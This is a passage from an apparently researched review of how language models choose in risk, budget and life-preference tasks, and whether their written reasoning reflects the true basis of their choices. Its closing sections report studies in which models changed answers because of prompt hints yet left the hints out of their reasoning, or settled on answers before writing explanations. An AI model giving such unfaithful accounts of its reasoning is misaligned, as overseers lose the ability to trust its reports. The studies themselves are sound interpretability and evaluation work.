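The models wrote these explanations in their visible replies. Mikaelson and colleagues introduce them as "not reasoning traces", but later call similar text "reasoning traces" and "CoT" (chain of thought). In several printed replies, the explanation appears in a marked block before the answer, so it could have influenced the choice. But reasoning can't be turned off in several leading models, and a hidden trace may have come before the explanation. The researchers also warn that such text may not reflect the real reasons for a choice.

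Besides using hand-picked examples, the researchers collected replies from an older and a newer model in each of seven families. They included all 13,538 replies that departed from the option with the higher expected value and a sample of those that followed it. Two language models from other developers coded the replies without being told which model had written them. The researchers kept a code only if the two models' coding agreed substantially, with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.61. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

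In all seven families, newer models were more likely to ignore the scenario in replies that followed expected value. The change was largest for OpenAI's models, from 35% of these replies for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. The older models could do the arithmetic too. Every model except GPT-4o, GPT-5.6 and Llama 3.3 stated an expected value in at least 93% of the replies that departed from it. Miscalculation explained at most 5% of the departures for any model outside the GLM family, where it reached 11%. The older models more often worked out the expected value and then departed from it because of the story, as Opus 5 did in the autonomy scenario. Opus 5 was not in the coded set, so the evidence about its reasoning comes from the researchers' reading and the responses they printed.

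The judges agreed well on whether a reply engaged with the scenario at all (kappa 0.83). They agreed poorly on whether a reply that engaged with the scenario then deliberately set it aside (kappa 0.22), and the researchers dropped that question. A study of budget tasks would probably have the same problem, because a trace that considers several things and then falls back on a formula may be just as hard to classify.

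### When a model names a utility function

Some of the Opus 5 replies do name textbook utility functions. These replies come from a scenario in which the model manages a teachers' pension fund. The safe fund returns a fixed percentage each year for a decade. The risky fund returns either 12% a year or 2% a year for the whole decade, with equal probability.

Two of the printed replies reach opposite conclusions about the same offer, a safe return of 5%. Both first use log utility to calculate that the risky fund is worth about as much as a sure 6.9% a year. Both then use a more cautious utility function with *constant relative risk aversion* (CRRA). Its coefficient is 1 − ρ from the CES family, which equals 1 for log utility.

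One reply states that a pension shortfall does far more harm than a surplus does good, that a risk-aversion coefficient of about 5 is appropriate, and that the safe fund is the better choice at that level. The other uses a coefficient of 10, calculates that the risky fund is still worth about 5.9% a year, and concludes that the risky fund is better under any reasonable degree of caution.

The two statements cannot both be right for the same gamble. A higher coefficient means more caution, so if the safe fund is better at 5, it must also be better at 10. The 5.9% figure is correct for a gamble on a single year's return, but in the scenario one draw sets the return for all ten years, after which each dollar has become either $3.11 or $1.22. For those amounts, a coefficient of 10 makes the risky fund worth only about 2.8% a year, and the safe fund is better at any coefficient of 3 or more. The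 model that chose the risky fund named a utility function but applied it to one year's return instead of the ten-year outcome.

A utility function did not settle the choice in either reply. In the cautious one, Opus 5 chose the coefficient to suit a concern it had already described, then discussed fiduciary duty before deciding. The other reply used two functions as checks and then discussed the fund's long horizon. Both are mainly cases of weighing considerations, with a formula as support. A coder who searched only for the phrase "log utility" would misclassify them.

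Mikaelson and colleagues found only 82 replies, out of more than 19,000 coded, that computed something more specific than plain expected value, such as wealth after compounding, a geometric mean or expected log utility. All but eight came from the pension scenario. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote 33 of them and GPT-5.6 wrote 25, while the older models together wrote nine. In 53 of the 82, the model still chose the option with the higher expected value.

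Meta's Llama 4 Maverick comes closer to imposing its own utility function, though it doesn't name one. Given gambles with no story, it treated the decision maker's attitude to risk as unspecified in its written reasoning and assumed a default, which was either risk-averse or risk-neutral depending on the size of the stakes. In a budget task, a model that changed its default from round to round could violate GARP in the same way as a chooser who switches from linear to Cobb-Douglas utility.

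### Guessing what the question is testing

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) reports that models with reasoning switched on maximize expected gains when the task does not state a goal. Its opening figure illustrates this with a choice between a sure $5 and a 10% chance of $100. In a thought bubble, the model reasons, "I should maximize my profit", and then compares the expected values.

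That text is part of a diagram, and the paper does not present it as the output of a particular model. The evidence for the claim is the choices themselves. With reasoning on, the small open model Qwen3-4B switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble at about the point where the gamble's expected value became higher. An expected-value maximizer would choose the same way, but these choices don't show what the model wrote.

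An appendix prints real traces from the related model Qwen3-8B, and their reasoning is much less tidy. The model had to choose between 100 dollars today and 105 dollars tomorrow, or declare itself indifferent. In the trace, it calculates that 100 dollars invested overnight at 0.05% a day would become 100.05 dollars, so waiting for the 105 dollars is better. It then calculates that the options would be equal at 5% a day, and describes that rate as unrealistic.

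The model should have waited, by its own calculation, but the question gave no interest rate, and the model kept returning to the missing rate without settling on a figure. It then wrote that "maybe the question is testing the concept that receiving money sooner is better". It rejected this as not necessarily true, went back and forth several more times, and answered "Indifferent".

The missing interest rate plays the same role here as the missing utility function in a budget task. The model tried to use a textbook method, found that the prompt had left out one of the inputs, and looked for clues about what the questioner had in mind. Its guess would count as a guess about the purpose of the question, but it does not seem to have produced the answer, since a model that acted on it would have taken the 100 dollars today.

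Another trace from the same appendix falls outside this category because the model was working out how to carry out an explicit request rather than guessing at a hidden purpose. The researchers had told the model to answer as a frightened person. It began by restating that the user wanted it to pretend to feel fear, then chose the 100 dollars today as the safer option. These are single examples from a small model, so they show that such reasoning occurs but not how common it is.

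### Choosing between two lives

The written reasoning looks very different in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026). Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans pairs of short life stories and asked, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" The stories covered work, family, hobbies, income and the age and cause of death.

The appendix prints four summaries of GPT-5.4's reasoning about one example pair of lives. In the first life, a person marries, has meaningful work and a joint income of $124,000, goes through a failed adoption and dies of cancer at 79. In the second, a musician earns $83,000, never marries or has children, and dies of meningitis at 73. The summaries come from separate runs. Each lists good and bad features of both lives, and all four favor the first. Three contain the words "I think I prefer", and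 the fourth has "I think I'll lean toward A".

In all four summaries, the model simply weighs considerations, without a formula. It could have combined the incomes and ages it had, for example by pricing each extra year of life, but these figures appear next to the marriage, the music and the stress without any common scale.

These summaries call for caution because they could leave out calculations that appear in the traces. The prompt also influenced the wording. It told GPT-5.4 that it was an adult American and asked which life it would prefer, so the model may be repeating the language of the question when it answers "I prefer". Abdel Haq and colleagues use the model to learn about human preferences and do not claim that it has preferences of its own.

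When GPT-5.4 answered directly with a single token, its choices implied dollar values for a longer life and for avoiding hardship at work that were within 50% of the human estimates. An economist can therefore fit an as-if utility function to these choices, although the model had no room to write one down and the printed summaries from the reasoning runs contain nothing like one.

### Which tasks invite a formula

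In the autonomy scenario, both outcomes are amounts of the same thing and the odds are known, so one line of arithmetic is enough to choose an option. The life stories also contain numbers, but a model would first have to assign dollar values to a year of life, a marriage, or a failed adoption. Models seem most likely to use a formula when the prompt supplies nearly all of its inputs.

In one of the dollar-payoff tasks that Mikaelson and colleagues ran, the instructions stated the gamble's expected value. A model that cites expected value in such a task is using a figure from the prompt, so a coder should not treat the citation as evidence that the model came up with the idea.

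Presenting goods abstractly also matters, because a formula leaves out reasons that a story would give the model. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) studied games in which a model divides a sum between itself and someone else. Most models favored equal splits, but when the social context was hidden, the models moved toward maximizing their own payoff. Equal splitting and payoff maximization are both simple rules, so the context may affect which rule a model uses as well as whether it uses one.

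Models can also take a decision rule from the scenario. Mikaelson and colleagues compared scenarios in which a bad outcome was just a lower number, such as fewer trips, with scenarios in which it had a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge. When there was a stated consequence, some models treated the threshold as something they must never risk crossing. When there was only a lower number, the prompt did not specify whether to maximize the number or be careful, and the researchers suggest that the models decided this anew in each reply. In these scenarios, the models' answers also varied more with the wording.

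Finally, a task may appear to have a correct answer. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) ran a large set of experiments originally designed to reveal human biases. Advanced models often gave the rational response in tasks about beliefs, but in tasks about preferences, responses became more human-like as models became more advanced. This is hard to reconcile with the trend toward expected value that Mikaelson and colleagues found in newer models. However, the two studies used different tasks, and a choice between a sure amount and an even gamble may look more like a math problem than many other preference questions do.

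The risk version of the budget task has most of the features that encourage models to use a formula: exact rates, known odds, payoffs in dollars and no story. Unlike a choice between two options, it also lets a model divide its points between assets. A model that maximizes expected value must put all 100 points on the asset that pays more per point. If it finds this too risky, it needs another way to decide how far to move toward an even split, such as log utility or a simple 50-50 rule. Named utility functions may therefore be more common in budget tasks than they were in these gambles. They should be less common in the food version, where meat and tomatoes have no shared unit of value, and in the social version, where a model can appeal to fairness. These predictions are based on similar tasks, and nobody has yet published the traces needed to test them.

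## How written reasoning changes consistency

A model that settles on a formula should become more consistent, because rewording the question does not change the formula's answer. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest this is why newer models answer questions about gambles more consistently. Experiments that compare reasoning with no reasoning mostly support the idea. Reasoning seems to help less, and sometimes to hurt, when the model's objective does not determine the choice or when the model changes its objective from one answer to the next.

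### From an assumed objective to consistent choices

The proposed mechanism has four steps:

1. The prompt leaves the goal open, and the model supplies one, such as the highest expected payoff.
2. Given that goal, the question has a single best answer.
3. The best answer depends on the payoffs, prices and odds, and does not depend on the wording, order or layout.
4. The model therefore makes the same choice in every version of the question, and its choices at different prices fit one utility function.

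For example, suppose a point earns 0.80 dollars on Asset A or 0.20 dollars on Asset B. In the reversed wording that Chen and colleagues used, 1.25 points earn a dollar on A and 5 points earn a dollar on B. A model that assumes log utility puts 50 points on each asset in both versions. A model that maximizes expected payoff calculates that A pays four times as much per point and puts all 100 points on A in both versions. A model with no objective might favor the asset with the larger number, which is A in the first version and B in the second.

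Writing can help a model state an objective and do the arithmetic, but the model may state a different objective next time. A model that starts afresh in each round might assume linear utility in one round and log utility in the next, and its choices can then violate GARP, as in the earlier two-round example. An objective may also leave ties. If two gambles have the same expected payoff, a model that maximizes only expected payoff could choose either, and its choice may depend on something irrelevant, such as which option comes first.

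Researchers also mean different things by consistency. The CCEI measures consistency across choices made at different prices within one run. Other studies repeat, reorder or reword a question and check whether the answer changes. A model could satisfy GARP in every run but assume log utility under one wording and linear utility under another. It could also give the same answers under every wording, yet violate GARP as prices change. A model that always applied the same utility formula correctly would pass both kinds of test, but passing one is only weak evidence that a model would pass the other.

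### Budget tasks leave little room to improve

Wang and colleagues gave four models the risk and social versions of the budget task, with 100 runs of 25 rounds for each model and version. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 are large, while Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B are small and can be downloaded by anyone. None is a reasoning model, and the prompt required two numbers in a fixed format without notes or comments. The scores therefore show how consistent models can be when they write no reasoning.

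The researchers also tried two other formats. In one, the model received all 25 rounds in a single prompt instead of one at a time. In the other, it picked from 21 listed ways of splitting the points.

| Average CCEI | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk, one round at a time | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.953 | 0.980 |
| Risk, all rounds in one prompt | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.841 | 0.739 |
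| Risk, 21 listed options | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.853 | 0.902 |
| Social, one round at a time | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.968 | 0.994 |
| Social, all rounds in one prompt | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.756 | 0.889 |
| Social, 21 listed options | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.936 | 0.916 |

In comparable experiments with people, average scores range from 0.881 to 0.980 for risk and from 0.860 to 0.967 for social choices. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 score above both ranges in every format.

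These scores are so high that written reasoning can hardly raise them. GPT-4o, for example, scores 1.000 when it replies with two bare numbers, so reasoning first can only match or lower that score. Comparing the two would show no benefit even if reasoning had completely changed how the model reached its allocations. Any improvement would have to appear in small models or awkward formats, such as the single prompt in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.739.

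The wording of the risk prompt may have contributed to the high scores, but it cannot be the main reason for them. The instruction was to find solutions that "maximize your payoff", whereas Chen and colleagues had asked for those "that you like most". A model could interpret the new wording as an instruction to maximize expected payoff, put everything on the better asset each time and score 1. But when the researchers removed the payment rule and returned to the older wording in a separate condition, GPT-4o's average fell by only 0.004. The social prompt used the older wording throughout.

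The small models had more trouble with the format changes. Wang and colleagues suggest that a single prompt makes it harder to reason through the rounds in sequence. The model must also match each answer to the right pair of rates in a long list. Writing out the steps for each round might help with both problems, but the required format did not allow it.

Another result suggests that Qwen2.5-7B was not following a formula. When the researchers multiplied all returns in the risk version by 10, 100 and 1,000, its average score fell to 0.932, 0.899 and 0.802. Scaling both returns equally leaves their ratio unchanged, so a model using any of the CES formulas would have divided its points exactly as before.

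Giving the models personas of different ages, backgrounds and occupations, including a mathematician, did not significantly change any model's consistency. In games such as dividing money with another player, personas changed the models' choices in more than a third of the tests. The tasks differ, but both results would fit if a persona can change the rule a model follows without making the model follow it less strictly.

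### Reasoning models and conversational models

Choices between gambles leave more room for improvement, and several experiments have directly varied how models reason about them. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared 20 models, some trained for reasoning and others for conversation. They built their questions from three pairs of gambles and varied the order of the options, whether the amounts were gains or losses, and whether the model had to explain its choice. They asked each model every question 10 times and gave the same gambles to 360 people in the United States.

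The researchers compared each model's choices with those of *economicus*, an imaginary chooser who always takes the option with the higher expected payoff. The correlation was between 0.86 and 1 for the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and below 0.5 for GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which behaved like conversational models. The order of the options and the description of outcomes as gains or losses hardly affected the reasoning models but strongly affected the conversational ones.

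These models differ in size, developer and training data, so reasoning might not be the cause. For a closer comparison, the researchers used open models that come in both a conversational and a reasoning version. They fitted a four-parameter formula from prospect theory, a standard account of how people choose between gambles, to each version's choices, then tested how well it predicted held-out choices. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual choices when the prompt stated the odds.

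| Model family | Conversational version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.73 | 1.00 |

A single as-if utility function accounts for nearly all of the reasoning versions' choices. For the conversational Qwen models, the best fit implies that they choose almost at random between losses. But the test uses only three pairs of gambles, and Ge and colleagues warn against treating the fitted parameters as precise estimates.

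The reasoning version in each pair has also had different training and usually writes more before it answers. Ge and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to training for mathematical reasoning. That training could make a model more likely to calculate even when it writes little, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the writing.

The researchers also replaced stated odds, such as a 70% chance of 100 dollars, with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs, so a model had to estimate the odds itself to calculate an expected payoff. Every leading model moved away from *economicus*, the conversational ones dramatically and the reasoning ones moderately. Most of the smaller open reasoning models also changed a lot. This fits the proposed mechanism, because a formula can produce stable choices only if the model can work out its inputs.

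### Short explanations helped more than mathematical ones

Ge and colleagues asked models for a choice alone, a choice with a one-sentence justification, or a choice with a brief mathematical explanation. Most models came closest to *economicus* when asked for one sentence, and asking for mathematics often undid part of that gain. If calculation made models consistent, asking for mathematics should have helped most.

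The pattern was clearest among conversational models, although Claude Haiku 4.5 moved away from *economicus* with either kind of explanation. More than half of the reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, hardly changed. Two others, Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Olmo-3-32B-Think, changed significantly only when asked for mathematics.

Ge and colleagues suggest that a model without training in mathematical reasoning may respond to a request for an explanation with more words and no better calculation. Another possibility is that some explanations came after the choice, too late to affect it, because the study did not separate these from explanations written before the choice. The result is a good reason to doubt that longer explanations always help, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a trace that a model completes before answering.

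Like the reasoning models, the human participants as a group were little affected by the order and framing of the options, yet their correlation with *economicus* was only 0.14. People can apparently be fairly consistent without maximizing expected payoff. But the researchers measured the share of people who chose each option, so individual switches in opposite directions would have canceled out.

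### Switching reasoning on and off

Testing the same model with and without reasoning keeps differences in training from affecting the comparison. Tak and colleagues did this with questions based on four axioms that together imply expected utility maximization. Completeness requires that a chooser can compare any two options. Transitivity requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Continuity rules out outcomes so good or bad that no change in the odds could offset them. Independence requires that a preference between two gambles stays the same when the same third gamble is mixed into both.

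Across model families and sizes, models satisfied the axioms more often with reasoning switched on. Some questions stated a clear goal and others left it open, so part of the improvement may come from following instructions more accurately. Only the questions without a stated goal test whether a model supplies its own.

The researchers fitted a utility function only to the models with reasoning on, because they judged the models too incoherent without reasoning for a fit to mean much. The small model Qwen3-4B had nearly linear utility in money and took the stated odds almost at face value. These estimates agree with the expected-value pattern described earlier, but they do not show how much reasoning changed the model's choices.

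Qwen3-4B was less neutral when choosing between two bets designed to have the same expected value. One had a known 50% chance of winning, and the other had unknown odds. The model strongly favored the known odds. An expected-value maximizer could choose either bet, so something other than expected value must explain this preference.

Reasoning also made models more responsive to instructions about emotion. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to act afraid, it almost never gambled, whatever the payoffs. This responsiveness is compatible with greater consistency, because a model that solves for an objective should ignore wording that doesn't affect the objective but can change every answer when an instruction replaces it.

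### Risk neutrality across GPT generations

Mikaelson and colleagues also compared the same models with and without written reasoning, using fifteen OpenAI models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6 in three sizes. The models chose between a gamble that paid 20 tokens or nothing with equal probability and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. The researchers asked each question 50 times. They changed the answer format and the order of the options, showed the eleven sure amounts together or separately, and told the model either to explain its thinking first or to answer directly. They left the models' built-in reasoning modes off so that direct answers involved no hidden reasoning.

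The average certainty equivalent of the full-size models rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Because the sure amounts increased in whole tokens, a model that prefers the gamble to 9 tokens but takes a sure 10 gets an estimate of about 9.5. The gamble's expected value is 10 tokens, so GPT-5.6 was in effect risk neutral. Over the same generations, the full-size models' answers also varied less between repeated runs and between formats.

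The smaller models improved less steadily. The certainty equivalent of the smallest ones fell from 8.97 tokens to 7.06 by GPT-5.4. In the GPT-5.6 generation, all three sizes were within half a token of risk neutrality.

The comparisons within each model are more informative, because two trends can occur together without having the same cause. The older models were closer to risk neutral when they explained their reasoning before answering than when they answered directly. They were also closer when they saw all the sure amounts together. The researchers argue that both conditions make it easier to calculate the expected value and compare it with the alternatives. If so, the older models were unstable partly because they could calculate in some formats but not in others.

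By GPT-5.6, the average across formats was almost exactly risk neutral, even though it included answers given without written reasoning. Half of 20 is easy to calculate, and a capable model can evidently do it without writing out the steps. Written steps would matter more in a budget task whose rates make the arithmetic harder, at least if the model is using a formula that needs those steps.

Showing all the questions together had the opposite effect in the budget tasks, where it made the small models much less consistent. The token gamble stays the same while the sure amount changes, so one calculation is enough for all eleven choices, but in a budget task the rates change every round, and most formulas require a new calculation each time.

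### Current models can reason and still be unstable

Mikaelson and colleagues then tested four newer models with more variations, including 37 rewordings of the prompt and 31 versions with an added sentence that should not affect the answer. One rewording replaced "50% chance" with "5 in 10 times", and one of the added sentences said that a financial advisor would review the answer. They left reasoning at each developer's default setting.

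The first row of the table gives the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent when the prompt stayed the same. The other rows give the largest difference between versions. For rewordings and added sentences, the figures cover only the most similar 80% of results, so a few versions may have had larger effects.

| Variation in tokens | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 |
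|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt repeated | 0.312 | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.034 |
| Rewordings | 0.860 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| Added sentences | 0.907 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Order of options | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Offers together or separate | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.022 |

Higher numbers mean less stable answers, so Opus 5 is by far the least stable of the four. One sentence in the paper describes it as the most stable, but this appears to be a mistake, since it contradicts the table and the rest of the paragraph. With a difference of 1.459 tokens, Opus 5 would accept some sure amounts in one layout and refuse them in the other.

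Opus 5 is newer and more capable than many models that behave consistently, so its instability is unlikely to come from errors in simple arithmetic, such as multiplying 20 by one half. In the scenarios described earlier, it often calculated the expected value and then gave reasons for choosing differently. If it does the same with tokens, it must decide each time how much caution is appropriate, and small changes in the prompt could affect that decision. The other three models may be stable because they stop reasoning once they have calculated the expected value.

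Even GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash do not always maximize expected value. Both became more cautious when the gambles involved larger sums, and the researchers warn that stable answers to one small gamble do not show that a model follows a general policy.

### When reasoning increases position bias

The clearest evidence against the mechanism comes from a robustness check in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. In the main experiment, models had to choose immediately between two portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how much the return varies. In the check, the researchers asked four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing.

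The utility function fitted to the choices is V = μ − β(μ² + σ²), where μ is the expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation and β measures risk aversion. Two other parameters are α, which measures the advantage of being listed first, and κ, which measures how strongly differences in utility affect the choice. If a model's choices depended only on the portfolios themselves, α would be zero.

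| Model | α, direct answer | α, with reasoning | κ, direct answer | κ, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.172 | 2.628 | 0.039 | 0.182 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.384 | 1.520 | 0.098 | 0.237 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.717 | 2.134 | 0.249 | 0.260 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.305 | −1.141 | 0.311 | 0.608 |

The units of α are log-odds. For two portfolios with equal utility, Llama 3.1 8B's odds of choosing the first option rose from about 1.2:1 to about 14:1. Ministral and Gemma also became more biased toward the first option, while Qwen3 8B switched to favoring the second.

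Reasoning also raised κ, so the models responded more strongly to the portfolios. Dividing α by κ gives the value of a position in units of utility, where one unit is roughly an extra percentage point of expected return. For Llama 3.1 8B, the advantage of the first position grew from about 4.5 units to 14.4. The bias also grew on this scale in the other three models, so the stronger response to the portfolios does not fully explain the increase in bias.

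The change in the direction of Qwen3 8B's bias deserves less weight, because even without reasoning the bias was positive with one set of portfolio pairs and negative with randomly drawn pairs.

The order of the portfolios matters mainly when the choice is close. In direct answers from seven open models, order never decided the choice when one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. It decided 14% of choices when the model had to trade return against risk, and 42% when the two portfolios had equal fitted utility. The researchers suggest that written reasoning may add new ways for order to influence the answer, or may rationalize a choice that order has already influenced.

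These results conflict with the finding by Ge and colleagues that order hardly affects reasoning models, but the studies differ in two important ways. The four small models wrote explanations because the prompt asked them to, whereas most of the reasoning models in the Ge study had special training. The portfolio task also gives no exchange rate between return and risk. A model could ignore risk and take the higher return, but none of the four did, since β stayed above zero in all of them. Reasoning lowered β in two models and raised it in the other two, so it did not move them toward a shared objective. Without an objective that settles the choice, writing about the options may just give the model more opportunities to produce reasons for choosing the first one.

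### Telling a model which objective to use

If models are inconsistent because they lack an objective, giving them one should make them more consistent. Bini and colleagues tried this with twelve models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Newer models' human-like answers to preference questions, mentioned earlier, were also inconsistent with expected utility. Most of Claude 3 Opus's answers were human-like on four of the six questions, compared with three for the smaller Claude 3 Haiku and one for the older Claude 2.

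One question tests whether the description of a gamble changes the choice. In one version, the chooser has received 1,000 dollars and can take another 500 for certain or a 50% chance of another 1,000. In the other, the chooser has received 2,000 dollars and must accept a certain loss of 500 or a 50% chance of losing 1,000. Both versions offer the same choice between a sure 1,500 dollars and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. Most people take the sure amount in the first version and gamble in the second.

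Both options in this question are worth 1,500 dollars on average, so they have the same expected value. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, the sure amount is the better choice both times. Telling a model to think like a rational investor who uses expected utility should therefore make its answers consistent, but this instruction increased rational responses by only 4.3% across all preference questions.

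The researchers then gave the model a four-step procedure for three of the questions and asked it to write out the steps. The model had to list the possible levels of wealth, compute the utility of each, weight each utility by its probability, and add up the results. This did not reduce the biases. Adding a summary of common human errors, with an instruction to avoid them, reduced rational responses by about 29%.

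These failures are strong evidence that naming an objective was not enough for models of that generation, but weaker evidence about reasoning models, which have extensive practice with such procedures. The reply format may also have mattered. It consisted of a choice, a confidence level, an explanation and a label for the type of reasoning. If the models wrote these in that order, they committed to a choice before explaining it.

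One finding supports the mechanism. When models labeled their own reasoning as analytical instead of intuitive, they gave about 40% more rational responses to the preference questions. But a model that had given a textbook answer might also be more likely to label its reasoning analytical, so the label may not reflect how it reasoned.

### Stability without expected value

Mikaelson and colleagues looked for cases that would separate stability from expected value maximization. They started with scenarios in which models usually turned down gambles with a higher expected value. If calculating expected value were the only source of stability, answers in all of these scenarios should have been unstable.

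The study compared three scenarios in which a bad outcome was only a smaller number with three in which it triggered a stated consequence. In the first kind, changes to the prompt moved the certainty equivalent by 0.15 to 0.24 on the study's normalized scale. In the second, they moved it by only 0.01 to 0.06, although the models departed from expected value just as much at the start.

The researchers tentatively attribute stability to settling on a single rule, whatever that rule is. A rule of never risking the stated consequence works as well as maximizing expected value, because a model can apply either one to every offer and rewording.

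In some scenarios without a stated consequence, such as one about agricultural policy, most of the instability came from adding a sentence giving the model the goal of maximizing a particular quantity. A sensible chooser might well respond to that sentence because it is relevant information, so the change in the models' answers is not a failure to ignore irrelevant wording. The change suggests that the models had not already settled on maximizing that quantity.

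The explanation is provisional because there are only three matched pairs. It fits the arithmetic of budget tasks, where a model that splits its points evenly in every round is as consistent as one that maximizes expected payoff. A reasoning model could reach either rule by writing a few sentences, and a model such as GPT-4o may be able to follow one without writing anything.

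## Whether the stated utility produced the choice

If a model splits its points evenly in every round and its reasoning traces contain the formula for log utility, it may have maximized log utility, or it may have split the points evenly by default and written the formula as a justification. The choices and traces could look the same either way, so telling the two explanations apart takes evidence about whether the traces are faithful.

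### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The tempting conclusion combines three claims:

1. Some utility function fits the model's choices.
2. The model's trace states a utility function.
3. The stated function produced the choices.

A model's choices can fit a utility function that doesn't appear in its output. In 2023, GPT-3.5-Turbo returned only numbers, but its allocations were close to those that maximize √a + √b. The function stated in a trace can also be unrelated to the choices, for example if the trace specifies log utility with equal weights but the model then puts 70 points on one asset. Even if the stated function and the allocation match, something else may have produced the allocation, such as a habit of splitting the budget evenly.

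A model's choices can also be inconsistent with one another even if each follows from the utility function stated in that round, for example when the model switches from linear to log utility between rounds.

A stated utility function could have produced a choice in two ways. The model might work out the answer from the text it has written, so that a different formula would have led to a different allocation. Or it might do the same calculation internally and then describe it accurately, in which case the answer doesn't depend on the text. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) adopts the stricter standard, which requires information from the prompt to reach the answer through the trace. By this standard, a trace can be sufficient for an answer without being necessary. For example, a reader could derive an even split from a trace that contains the log formula, even if the model got the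 split directly from the prompt.

Researchers often treat a trace as an explanation anyway. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,000 recent papers about written reasoning and found that about 22% relied on it to explain what a model was doing.

### Causes that models do not mention

In most tests of faithfulness, researchers add a feature to the prompt that could change the model's answer, then check whether the model mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023, before reasoning models existed. They added misleading features, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models changed their answers in response but did not mention these features in their explanations.

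Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* applied the method to reasoning models. The researchers added six types of hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026).

Young then tested the same six types of hints on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

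In a budget task, an irrelevant feature of the prompt, such as the order of the assets or whether rates are per point or per dollar, plays the same role as a hint. A trace could contain a correct log-utility derivation and still leave out the feature that led the model to choose log utility over linear utility.

Zaman and Srivastava (2026) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that these tests confuse an incomplete trace with an unfaithful one, since a short text can't list everything that influenced an answer. For some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Models also mentioned the hint more often when allowed more computation at answer time, as much as 90% of the time in some settings. By this argument, a trace that omits why the model chose log utility may still accurately describe how it got from log utility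 to 50 points.

### Calculations that a model has to write out

Hints in these experiments are usually simple. A model can understand "a professor thinks the answer is A" without writing anything, so it has no need to mention the professor. To test what happens when a model does need to write, the evaluation organization METR gave models math problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers (*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, 2025). Some clues were small puzzles. In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complex for the model to use without written reasoning. METR found only three of these runs in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue.

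The standard was lenient. A trace passed if it showed how the model had worked out the clue, even if the model pretended to have seen the numbers in a dream. When METR required the model to acknowledge the clue, models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. METR had also used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which might have made them more open about using them.

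If the same pattern holds in budget tasks, a trace is more trustworthy about the calculation than about why the model chose the formula. The amount of calculation depends on the formula. A model can reach the even split of equal-weight log utility without writing out any steps. But if it assumes a risk-aversion coefficient of 3, and a dollar from Asset A costs 1 point while a dollar from Asset B costs 2, the best ratio of A dollars to B dollars is the cube root of 2, or about 1.26, which requires spending about 38.6 points on A. A small model that keeps giving such figures at new prices has probably used its written steps to calculate them.

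Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this link between difficulty and reliance on the text. They took traces that led to correct answers, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Changing the numbers in a step led Gemma-2-9B to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on grade-school math problems and 64.5% of the time on harder arithmetic. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose from about 12% to about 78%.

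DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on a reasoning model's output, was much less likely to follow an altered step, with error rates between 2.7% and 16.8% on the three sets of questions. A model's trace may be accurate even if the model ignores an altered step, since it may know a correct route to the answer and describe it correctly. All three models are small, and a problem that a small model has to work through in writing may be trivial for a leading one.

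### Answers that come before the reasoning

Other experiments suggest that models often have an answer before they start writing their reasoning. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, researchers cut off traces after each sentence and forced the model to answer. The small reasoning model Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of questions. After the last change, it wrote another 760 tokens on average.

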